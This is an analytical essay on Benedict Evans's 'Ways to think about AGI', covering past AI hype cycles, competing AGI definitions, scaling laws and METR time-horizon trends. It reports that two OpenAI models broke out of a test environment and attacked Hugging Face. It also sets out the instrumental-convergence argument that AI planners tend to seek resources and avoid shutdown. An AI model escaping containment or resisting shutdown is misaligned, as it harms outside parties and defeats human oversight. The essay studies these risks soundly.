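# Benedict Evans's "Ways to think about AGI" and his skepticism of AGI claims

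## Evans's 2024 essay and the earlier waves of AI optimism

*Ways to think about AGI* is a short essay that the technology analyst Benedict Evans published on his website on 4 May 2024. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with the general reasoning ability that people have, though the term has no agreed definition. Evans argues that nobody can say how close machines are to general intelligence because nobody has a theory of it. He was writing about 18 months after ChatGPT was released, when some researchers who had thought AGI was decades away were starting to say that it might be much nearer. They had changed their minds because of large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text and include the models behind ChatGPT.

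Evans studies markets and is not an AI researcher. He began as an equity analyst in investment banking, then held strategy and business-development jobs at Orange, Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to the Computer History Museum. In February 2014 he joined the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He stayed until 2020, then returned to London and joined the venture firm Mosaic. He now works independently. He sends a weekly newsletter to nearly 200,000 people and produces two large presentations a year, most recently *AI Questions* in November 2026.

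A version of the essay probably ran in the Financial Times first, though the evidence is indirect. IADS, an association of department stores, summarised an article by Evans in *Is AGI a tangible objective?* (2024) and gave its source as the Financial Times of April 2024. The website Today in the Markets reposted a text with nearly the same opening as the essay, under the line "The writer is a technology analyst", which is how the Financial Times introduces outside contributors.

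### The argument

Evans moves by anecdote and analogy, so the order of the essay is looser than the order of its reasoning. In steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The experts disagree, and they admit that they do not know. For every one who thinks AGI might be close there is another who does not. Some expect LLMs to get there by growing larger; others think the field still needs "an unknown number of unknown further breakthroughs".
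2. They do not know because they have no theory to consult. Nobody can say what general intelligence is, or why people seem to have more of it than dogs. Nor can anybody say why LLMs work so well or how much they can improve. An expert's view of AGI is therefore a matter of instinct, and a survey that averages many such views does not turn them into knowledge.
3. Definitions and analogies cannot fill the gap. Anyone who defines AGI as a superior being that escapes all controls has assumed the danger instead of showing it. Comparisons with nuclear fission or meteorites borrow a certainty that people have about fission and meteorites and lack about AGI.
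4. The risk is therefore unknown. It may be real, but nobody can say how large it is or what form it would take.
5. By default, expect LLMs to become more software and more automation, with the pain and scandal that automation usually brings.

In the fourth step, Evans responds to the people he calls "doomers", who argue that AGI could emerge spontaneously from current research and threaten humanity. They want urgent government action. Evans suspects some companies of encouraging this fear to keep competitors out, but acknowledges that plenty of it is sincere.

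Evans claims less than a list of his steps might suggest. He knows of no reason why AGI cannot be created, and observes that it does not appear to violate any law of physics. He answers "Maybe, yes!" when he asks whether ever larger LLMs will lead to AGI. He presents even the fifth step as the answer he prefers, without offering proof.

The fifth step does not follow from the first four, which conclude only that we don't know what will happen. That by itself does not favour one outcome over another. Evans leans towards "more software" largely because of history, as he expects LLMs to "follow all the other waves of AI". He spends only a few sentences on those waves, although much of his argument depends on them.

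### The waves since 1946

Evans begins his history with "A Logic Named Joe", a story by his grandfather that *Astounding Science Fiction* published in March 1946. His grandfather usually wrote as Murray Leinster, but the magazine used his real name, Will F. Jenkins. In the story, every household has a "logic", a computer on a worldwide network that handles banking, news and video calls. One logic, Joe, begins to give helpful answers to any request, including how to make an undetectable poison or rob a bank. Panic follows until a repairman finds Joe and turns him off. Evans takes the story as a sign that people have wondered about thinking machines for as long as they have thought about computers. He writes that every few decades since then, a wave of excitement has ended in disappointment and an "AI winter", a period of lost funding and interest.

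The first wave of AI optimism included explicit predictions of human-level intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that Alan Turing, in the paper that proposed the imitation game, expected a machine to think as well as a person by 2000 and estimated that the work would take sixty programmers fifty years. In 1958 the US Navy introduced the perceptron, an early neural network. The Navy told The New York Times that it would lead to machines able to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious, according to The Conversation's *We've been here before*. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Part of this confidence came from chess. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1983 book co-written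 by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum. According to the book, the young researchers of the 1950s and 60s believed that finding the essence of great chess would mean reaching the core of human intellect.

The wave stalled first for technical reasons. Programs searched through possible moves or logical steps, and the number of possibilities exploded on realistic problems. Demonstrations hid this difficulty. Terry Winograd's 1971 program SHRDLU discussed a table of toy blocks in fluent English, but Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable even within its tiny world. Disappointment then led to funding cuts. A 1966 committee report ended American funding for machine translation, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government grounds to cut most of its support for AI research.

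It is less clear than Evans implies whether this amounted to a winter. In the Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, the historian Thomas Haigh reports that the main American computing society's special interest group on AI had 1,241 members when Lighthill reported in 1973. By mid-1978, after the supposed worst years, membership had nearly tripled to 3,500. The cuts fell on a few famous laboratories whose members later wrote the memoirs, while the rest of the field grew. Membership measures interest rather than progress, so Haigh's figures don't cast doubt on the technical failures, but they do weaken the idea that the field collapsed every time its promises failed.

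The second wave, in the 1980s, centred on expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of rules engineers had gathered by interviewing human specialists. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into working configurations. The company estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. Haigh's second column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, explains that software meant to replace experts required companies to hire new experts to maintain it; by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules. The systems could not learn, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that they gave unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered. At a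 panel in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott had described a coming collapse that some colleagues were already calling an "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. It came within about five years and, by Haigh's count, lasted two decades.

This second episode fits only half of Evans's account. Expert systems did become just more software, and Senator records that rule-processing ended up as a feature of databases from Oracle and other companies. But few people in the 1980s were promising AGI. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about narrow, saleable programs, and the collection of forecasts he examined contains only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. One exception was Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the 1980s and aimed to write down enough everyday knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading. It never achieved that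 aim. Before LLMs, the field as a whole may have wrongly believed AGI to be near only once, between 1956 and about 1973.

### The forecast attributed to Minsky

Evans quotes only one forecast from the earlier waves, the most famous one. According to Evans, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that a machine as generally intelligent as an ordinary person would exist in "from three to eight years". The words come from Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article in Life magazine of 20 November 1970 about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In Darrach's account, Minsky added that the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that it would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Darrach reports that other researchers found the timetable somewhat wishful and commonly asked for 15 years.

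Muehlhauser collected evidence that Minsky disputed the quotation. Daniel Crevier, a historian of the field, writes that Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print. Another historian, Pamela McCorduck, says he wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky himself called the quotation "made up". Darrach was also a careless reporter who misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He opens with the robot rolling down a corridor, looking into one room after another and solving a puzzle with a ramp, but Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him.

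It is still unclear what Minsky said. The denials are reported in later books, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky recalled thinking at the time that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest use of that line by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find was from 1981. Evans repeats the quotation as fact, but it is best treated as doubtful.

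Evans's point holds without that evidence, because Minsky published a similar prediction. In a 1967 book, he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation later, the field was in the middle of its real AI winter.

However, the failed forecasts that people remember came from the most confident researchers, and Minsky was not typical of his profession. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, found that 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. The last group expected them after 2022, and nothing in the earlier waves proved it wrong. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer.

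### What a run of failures can show

Evans treats past errors as a reason "to hesitate", not as proof that today's scientists are wrong. He calls it one of the most basic fallacies in technology forecasting to argue that because people were wrong about one thing in the past, they must be wrong about another now.

Hesitation is about the right response, because a poor forecasting record takes away a reason to believe that AGI is near without giving a reason to believe that it is far off. Suppose prominent researchers announce that AGI is near in nine cases out of ten when it is, and in three out of ten when it is not. Their announcement then triples the odds that AGI is near, and a listener should take notice. If past false alarms persuade the listener that the second figure is closer to eight in ten, the same announcement multiplies the odds by only nine-eighths, which barely changes them.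 It would lower the odds only if researchers were less likely to announce AGI when it is near than when it is far off, and nobody has suggested this.

The record of failed forecasts is weaker evidence for raising the listener's second figure than it looks. About 70 per cent of the forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection come from three clusters: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. People who read and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes, so dozens of failed predictions may reflect only a few independent errors. Every forecast of a first event also fails until the event happens, so the list of failures is longest just before a success. Haigh points out that computer scientists of the same era were also far too optimistic about graphics, databases and communication by computer,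 and that the field eventually met and exceeded those predictions.

The methods have also changed. The early programs failed because the number of possibilities they had to search grew too quickly, and expert systems failed because people had to write and maintain every rule by hand. LLMs have neither problem. They extract their knowledge from enormous quantities of text, though, as Senator notes, that knowledge may be inaccurate and is very hard to inspect. Hardware has changed as much. In 1961 Minsky thought it just possible that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than that machine, so failure on an IBM 704 is very little evidence that AI will fail on modern hardware.

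Neural networks offer a test of the inference. By the early 1980s their record of failure was at least as bad as that of AI in general, and Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed attempts to build learning programs from random networks in two sentences, because "none of them have met with any degree of success". This was accurate about the past. But a small group of researchers carried on under other names, such as pattern recognition, and in the 2010s their approach, from which LLMs descend, took over the field. Hesitating about neural networks in 1983 because of their record would have been fine, but ruling them out would have meant missing the technology that Evans is writing about.

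Some causes of past error carry over to a new method because they come from the people involved, not the technology. Haigh argues that early AI depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close, and anyone who must raise money for LLMs has a similar incentive. Researchers have also long treated success on a simple task as the first step towards general intelligence, and discovered the next obstacle only when they reached it. These are good reasons to discount a confident date for AGI from a company that is selling the product.

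The best sceptics of the first wave also had other reasons for doubt. In a 1965 critique, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined what the AI programs of the day did and argued that their methods would not extend to ordinary human thinking. Muehlhauser had expected to find the critique weak, but judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Anyone who expects LLMs to go the way of the earlier waves, and is not merely unsure, needs a similar argument about LLMs. Evans's own second step implies that he does not have one, because if nobody knows why LLMs work or how much they can improve, nobody knows that they will stall where expert systems did.

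## What "AGI" means and whether its dangers are assumed in the definition

Evans thinks the word "AGI" is part of the problem. He calls AGI "a thought experiment, or, one could suggest, a place-holder", a term for something nobody has built or properly described. A place-holder can be useful. Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909, more than forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and biologists did good work with it in the meantime, checking their ideas by breeding plants and flies. But Evans complains that people reason about AGI from the meaning of the word, with nothing to check their conclusions against.

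### Evans's test cases

People usually imagine AGI as a system that can take on any task, is smarter than people, works faster than they do and has aims of its own. Evans's examples show that a system can have some of these properties without the others.

Calculators do superhuman arithmetic and databases have superhuman memories, but neither can do anything else. Evans writes that they understand their work no better than a dishwasher understands dishes. A dog, by contrast, has general intelligence without being clever, and its sense of smell is superhuman. AGI might likewise be very useful but no brighter than a dog.

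An AGI might also be much faster than a person but no more intelligent. This is less reassuring than Evans makes it sound, because a program as capable as a competent engineer but fifty times as fast would finish a year's work in about a week, and its owner could run many copies.

Evans takes his last example from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who suggested that even if the universe has a purpose and people can discover it, there is no a priori reason it must be interesting. Evans adds that God might be real but boring, and might not care about us. He means that nobody knows what kind of AGI would emerge. But a powerful system that does not care about people is what many who fear AGI have in mind. They expect it to pursue some other goal and treat people as obstacles, without hating them.

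### The AI effect

Evans repeats an old joke that "AI" means whatever computers can't do yet, because people call a program just software once it works. This habit is known as the AI effect, and he suspects the same will happen to "AGI". He noticed that Mark Zuckerberg, talking about Meta's Llama 3 model in 2024, described general intelligence as something that would arrive in stages. Evans guesses that people may look at "Llama 6 or ChatGPT 7", decide that it is just software, and need another term.

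AI researchers tend to resent the AI effect as a way of denying them credit, but people are sometimes right to stop calling something AI, as with chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else. Its win showed that chess needs less general intelligence than the early AI researchers had thought.

LLMs are harder to explain away like this, because a single model does so many different things. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes a video OpenAI released with the model on 3 September 2026, in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Someone can still deny that this is AGI, but they have to name an ability the model lacks. Calling it software isn't enough, since AGI would be software too.

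### The circularity charge

The most serious accusation in the essay is that people who fear AGI have built the danger into their definition. The argument Evans objects to runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI is in effect a new life form, equal to people in every way except perhaps in having a body, and this includes awareness, emotions and rights.
2. With more computing power, which is available, it would become far more intelligent.
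3. It could immediately break out of any controls.
4. Therefore AGI is dangerous.

Evans says "you've just begged the question", which is not quite right, strictly speaking. To beg the question is to assume the conclusion, and only the argument's opening statement is a definition. The claims about growth and escape are predictions, and someone might have evidence for them. The argument becomes circular if its defender makes those predictions part of the meaning of "AGI", so that a system that failed to escape would not count as AGI. Otherwise, its fault is that it offers no support for its premises, though someone may find support later.

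Some evidence has emerged for the claim about escape. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of two models during a cybersecurity assessment called ExploitGym. The models hacked their way out of the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. One breached test environment falls far short of showing that a model could escape "any controls", but the claim no longer rests purely on assumption.

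The definition of AGI does little to establish that it would be dangerous. Awareness and emotions don't make a system dangerous, and a being that was merely equal to people would be about as threatening as one more person. The argument also leaves out a reason to think the system would want something that conflicted with human interests. Without such a conflict, even a brilliant system that nobody could contain would be harmless.

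### Anselm's proof

Evans compares this reasoning to Anselm's proof of God's existence. He writes that anyone who defines God as something that exists has proved that God exists but will persuade nobody.

In the *Proslogion*, Anselm, an eleventh-century monk who became Archbishop of Canterbury, defined God as that than which nothing greater can be thought. He argued that even a fool who denies God understands those words, so God exists at least in the fool's mind. He also assumed that it is greater to exist in reality than in the mind alone. If God existed only in the mind, the fool could think of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality, which would contradict the definition. Anselm concluded that God must exist in reality. He derives God's existence instead of stipulating it in the definition, and a reader can dispute his premise about greatness.

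Another monk, Gaunilo, disputed the argument in Anselm's lifetime. He wrote that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists, because an island that existed only in the mind would be less excellent than a real one. The parody shows that the argument has gone wrong but doesn't identify the faulty step. Immanuel Kant proposed one seven centuries later, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He argued that existence is not a property that adds anything to a concept. A hundred real coins, for example, contain no more coins than a hundred imagined ones. To say that a thing exists is to say that something in the world matches the concept, and nobody can discover this by examining the concept.

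Evans's one-line version of the proof leaves out the step about greatness and is closer to Descartes's argument, which treats existence as one of the perfections that belong to God by definition. Evans also writes that philosophers took centuries to work out why the proof was invalid, but the matter is less settled than that suggests. Philosophers still argue about Kant's diagnosis, and some modern versions of the proof are logically valid, so the dispute is over their premises.

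Kant's point applies to AGI, because even a detailed definition cannot show that anyone will build the thing defined. But Anselm was trying to prove that something exists, whereas the argument about AGI concerns what a machine would do if it existed. It is reasonable to work that out before anyone builds the machine, just as engineers work out how a bridge will behave before building it.

### Arguments that do not assume the danger

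The best-known arguments about AI risk are conditional in this way, and they give reasons for the dangerous behaviour. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems built for different purposes would tend to seek some of the same things, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed as "instrumental convergence". A system that plans ahead in pursuit of almost any goal is more likely to succeed with more money and computing power, and less likely to succeed if somebody switches it off. A capable planner will take this into account and tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, unless its goals or design give it a reason not to. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The argument doesn't require the system to have awareness, emotions or hostility.

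The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI separates the definition from the danger even further. Carlsmith defined the systems by their advanced abilities, their capacity to plan and their understanding of their strategic situation. He considered separately whether people would build such systems, whether the systems would be hard to align with human intentions, and whether they would seek power and get it. He assigned a probability to each premise and multiplied them to get about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Most of those premises would have been unnecessary if he had defined AI as dangerous.

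Evans's charge does not apply to these arguments, though they are open to other objections. The phrase "almost any goal" covers every goal a system could possibly have, whereas training selects a few, far from randomly, and may produce systems with no stable goals at all. Carlsmith's probabilities are personal judgements, so Evans's remark that expert views of AGI are instinctive applies to them.

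The charge does apply to anyone who calls a system superintelligent and concludes from the word alone that no precaution could contain it. It also applies to optimists who define AGI as the machine that will cure every disease, and to people who change definitions halfway, for instance by accepting a company's announcement that AGI has arrived and then attributing to its product everything Bostrom feared from a superintelligence.

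### Attempts to supply a definition

Evans wrote that nobody has a coherent theoretical model of general intelligence, but there are plenty of definitions. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has collected several. OpenAI's is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while the AI researcher François Chollet proposes a system that can efficiently learn new skills outside its training data. Another, by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, requires a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". That is close to the life form in Evans's account, so he did not make up the idea he criticizes, but the other definitions on Toner's list leave out inner life.

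According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, Goertzel introduced the term around 2007 as a contrast to "narrow" AI. In the same year, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. A formal account of general intelligence therefore existed long before Evans wrote. But nobody can compute the sum, even in principle, so he could not have used it to measure how close an LLM was to general intelligence.

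OpenAI's charter defines AGI more practically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This leaves open whether manual work counts. The threshold may also move, because once software does a job cheaply, that job's share of the economy's value shrinks and the share of work that still needs people grows.

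In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a scale. They rated how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it covers. Performance ranged from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, through "competent", at least the level of the median skilled adult, to superhuman. They classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. They did not count calculator software as AI. This approach handles Evans's examples of calculators and dogs well, but they left the choice of tests to later work.

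*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and specifies tests for it. The paper takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. It adapts its tests from those that psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that earns all hundred is AGI. The score excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

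| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

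The authors include Omohundro, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, so people who disagree about a lot can agree on a definition. Their total score still depends on some debatable choices. Adding the points lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Multiplying them instead would give GPT-5 a zero, because it earned no points for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

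Using human tests is a choice. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to psychologists, who already define it as the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. People show this tendency, but the table suggests that the same abilities don't rise together in machines.

Hendrycks and his co-authors answer the complaint that nobody can say what would count as AGI, but they don't supply the theory that Evans asked for. They give GPT-5 a zero for memory storage, which shows a weakness but not how hard it would be to fix.

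GPT-5 is the newest model they scored, and more recent results make their choices matter more. Forlini reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar situations, against 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous best model. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that Astra ran inside an OpenAI system that saved its progress and condensed the long interaction so that it could keep learning. Someone's decision to call Astra AGI could now depend on whether they count that system as the model's own memory.

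### The declarations of 2026

Several people announced in 2026 that AGI had already arrived. The novelist Robin Sloan did so on 4 January, in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*. The venture capital firm Sequoia, in its essay *2026*, called AI agents that work on long tasks "functionally AGI". Sequoia also recalled that leading researchers, when asked to define AGI, had said they would know it when they saw it. The academics Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that human-level machine intelligence had arrived by any reasonable criteria. Their case was that general intelligence requires breadth and depth but not perfection, according to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*.

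*'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm where Evans once worked, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in June that AI had reached AGI about three months earlier. Fried reports that at the launch of Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that it has become a marketing term.

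Brockman did not show that Astra met the definition in his company's charter. Bauschard judged that the public evidence did not yet show that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, and settled on the term "proto-AGI". Andreessen, Sequoia and Brockman also have money at stake, though that objection does not apply to the *Nature* article.

Evans's guess about how people would use the word "AGI" was about half right. Brockman said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had originally predicted, which is close to what Evans took Zuckerberg to mean. But Evans imagined people refusing to apply the label to a system that might deserve it, whereas in 2026 prominent people applied it before anyone had agreed on the criteria.

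The companies had also been changing their criteria for AGI. At the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that AGI would come when AIs could learn continuously. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* remarks that Altman did not seem to have singled out continuous learning before.

Evans has continued to joke about the term. In *AI Eats the World* (Evans and Torenberg, 2025), a December 2025 episode of Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, he joked that either AGI is already here and is only software, or it is five years away and always will be, according to TeamDay's summary. He added that people seem to use "AI" for new things and "AGI" for new and scary things. The joke about timing works only if nobody fixes a test in advance. Under the test from Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI would arrive on the date a system first earned all hundred points. Lenny's Podcast's *A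 rational conversation on where AI is actually going* (2026) includes a segment on why AGI definitions keep shifting. In that interview, according to Summify, Evans quoted a scientist's definition of AI as whatever machines can't do yet, which again describes the AI effect.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks instead that the definitions are blurring because AGI is near. He compares it to a road trip, where the name of a city is enough to steer by until the driver reaches the suburbs and has to choose a street. This fits much of the recent argument. When GPT-4 scored 27 per cent, it hardly mattered whether AGI needed long-term memory, because the model fell short either way. But Goertzel's and Legg's definitions already differed on feelings in 2007, when no machine was close to meeting either, so blurred definitions alone are poor evidence that AGI is near.

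## Whether anyone can tell how close AGI is

Evans thinks nobody can measure how fast machines are catching up with people, and he explains why by comparing AGI with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and rocket engineering. They knew why their rockets went up, what would happen if they made one 25 per cent bigger, and how far away the moon was. Evans writes that Isaac Newton could have done the maths from the Saturn rocket's specifications. By contrast, nobody can explain why LLMs work, and nobody knows the limit on their size or the distance left to AGI. Companies still keep making them bigger, and Evans concedes that they seem to be getting close.

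### Building without a theory

The analogy slightly overstates how well the Apollo engineers understood their rockets. Newton could have worked out the trajectory, but Evans also writes that engineers knew why the rockets didn't explode, and for a while they didn't know. In 1962 an F-1 engine, the type that would power the Saturn V's first stage, destroyed itself on a test stand when the pressure in its combustion chamber began to oscillate. The engineers had no theory that showed how to prevent this. Roger Bilstein's history of the rockets, *Stages to Saturn*, describes how they set off small bombs inside running engines and kept changing the design until the oscillations died away.

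People can therefore build a machine that works before they fully understand it. Evans anticipates this reply and mentions the view that AI is in an empirical stage, in which observation comes before theory, as Galileo came before Newton. He answers that we can watch the rocket going up and still not know how far away the moon is. Much of his case therefore rests on our not knowing how far away AGI is. Not knowing why LLMs work would be tolerable if somebody could say what a larger one will do and how much more AGI requires.

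### What a larger model would do

Part of the answer has existed since 2020. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained many language models for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. With the best choice of model size for each computing budget, the loss followed a smooth curve:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

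L is the loss, C is the computing power spent on training, and C₀ is a constant the researchers fitted to their results. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. The formula can be used to answer Evans's question about a rocket that is 25 per cent bigger. With 25 per cent more computing power, the loss falls by about 1.1 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power.

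This is a scaling law, a curve fitted to experiments with no explanation of why it holds. Researchers at DeepMind revised it in 2022 after finding that Kaplan's team had recommended models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from. Such curves can still be useful for prediction. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

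Apollo's engineers could predict whether the rocket would reach the Moon, which was what they cared about. Loss is only loosely connected to what people want from a model. It averages over all the text, most of which is easy to predict, so an ability that depends on a few hard steps may barely affect it. Small gains in accuracy can also have sudden effects. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it completes the task 90 per cent of the time.

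OpenAI correctly predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but some other abilities were harder to predict. On a test that asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Kaplan's formula also leaves out reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a method that has become central since 2024. A model makes many attempts, a computer checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Researchers can't use the text-prediction curve to forecast how much this training can improve a model. Evans is therefore right that nobody can calculate what a larger LLM will be able to do, but he overstates how little is known by leaving out what researchers can predict.

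### How far away the moon is

Evans makes the stronger claim that nobody can put humans and ChatGPT on the same graph and extend a line to the date when they meet, even if they assume that progress continues at its present pace. Ten months after his essay, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a chart that comes close to doing this.

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It paid people to do software tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to twelve LLMs released between 2019 and 2025, and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. According to emptysqua.re's *Review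 measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. It doubled about every seven months over that period.

It has since grown faster. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says it has doubled every four months since mid-2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR was running out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

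In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). They added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The table extends this line from 12 hours in February 2026 to show when the 50 per cent horizon would reach various lengths.

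| Length of task | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | April 2030 | July 2033 |

The dates depend more on the choice of row than on the starting point. At the faster rate, starting from the top of METR's confidence interval brings them forward by about nine months, and starting from the bottom pushes them back by about five. Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was only 70 minutes, so requiring that reliability adds about 13 months if the horizon grows at the same rate. But the table can't show which row, if any, amounts to AGI.

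The trend may also not last. In his November 2025 presentation, Evans warned that people in a bubble draw straight lines on log-scale charts, and METR's trend is such a line. So far it has bent upwards. A blog post on the faster rate, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power, but still gives a median of three years to AGI. AI itself could instead speed up progress. Newsroom America also mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

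The choice of tasks limits what the line can show. They are mostly well-specified software problems, which Wiblin thinks may be what AI does best. The human times come from people who had never seen the code before, and someone who worked on it every day might need as little as a tenth of the time. On tasks where models have a 50 per cent success rate overall, METR's rule of thumb is that they always complete about a third, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest, so a second try often won't fix a failure.

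Models do worse when a task calls for judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. METR (2026) wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more recent Anthropic model, was a substantial step up on tasks whose results a computer can check, but probably could not fully automate AI research.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers more kinds of task. It combines results from about 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it would reach 188 in November 2027 and 230 in November 2030. Neither score is a threshold for AGI, because Epoch designed the index to compare models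 with one another.

A high score doesn't show that a model can do a person's job either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on the index, on work from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.
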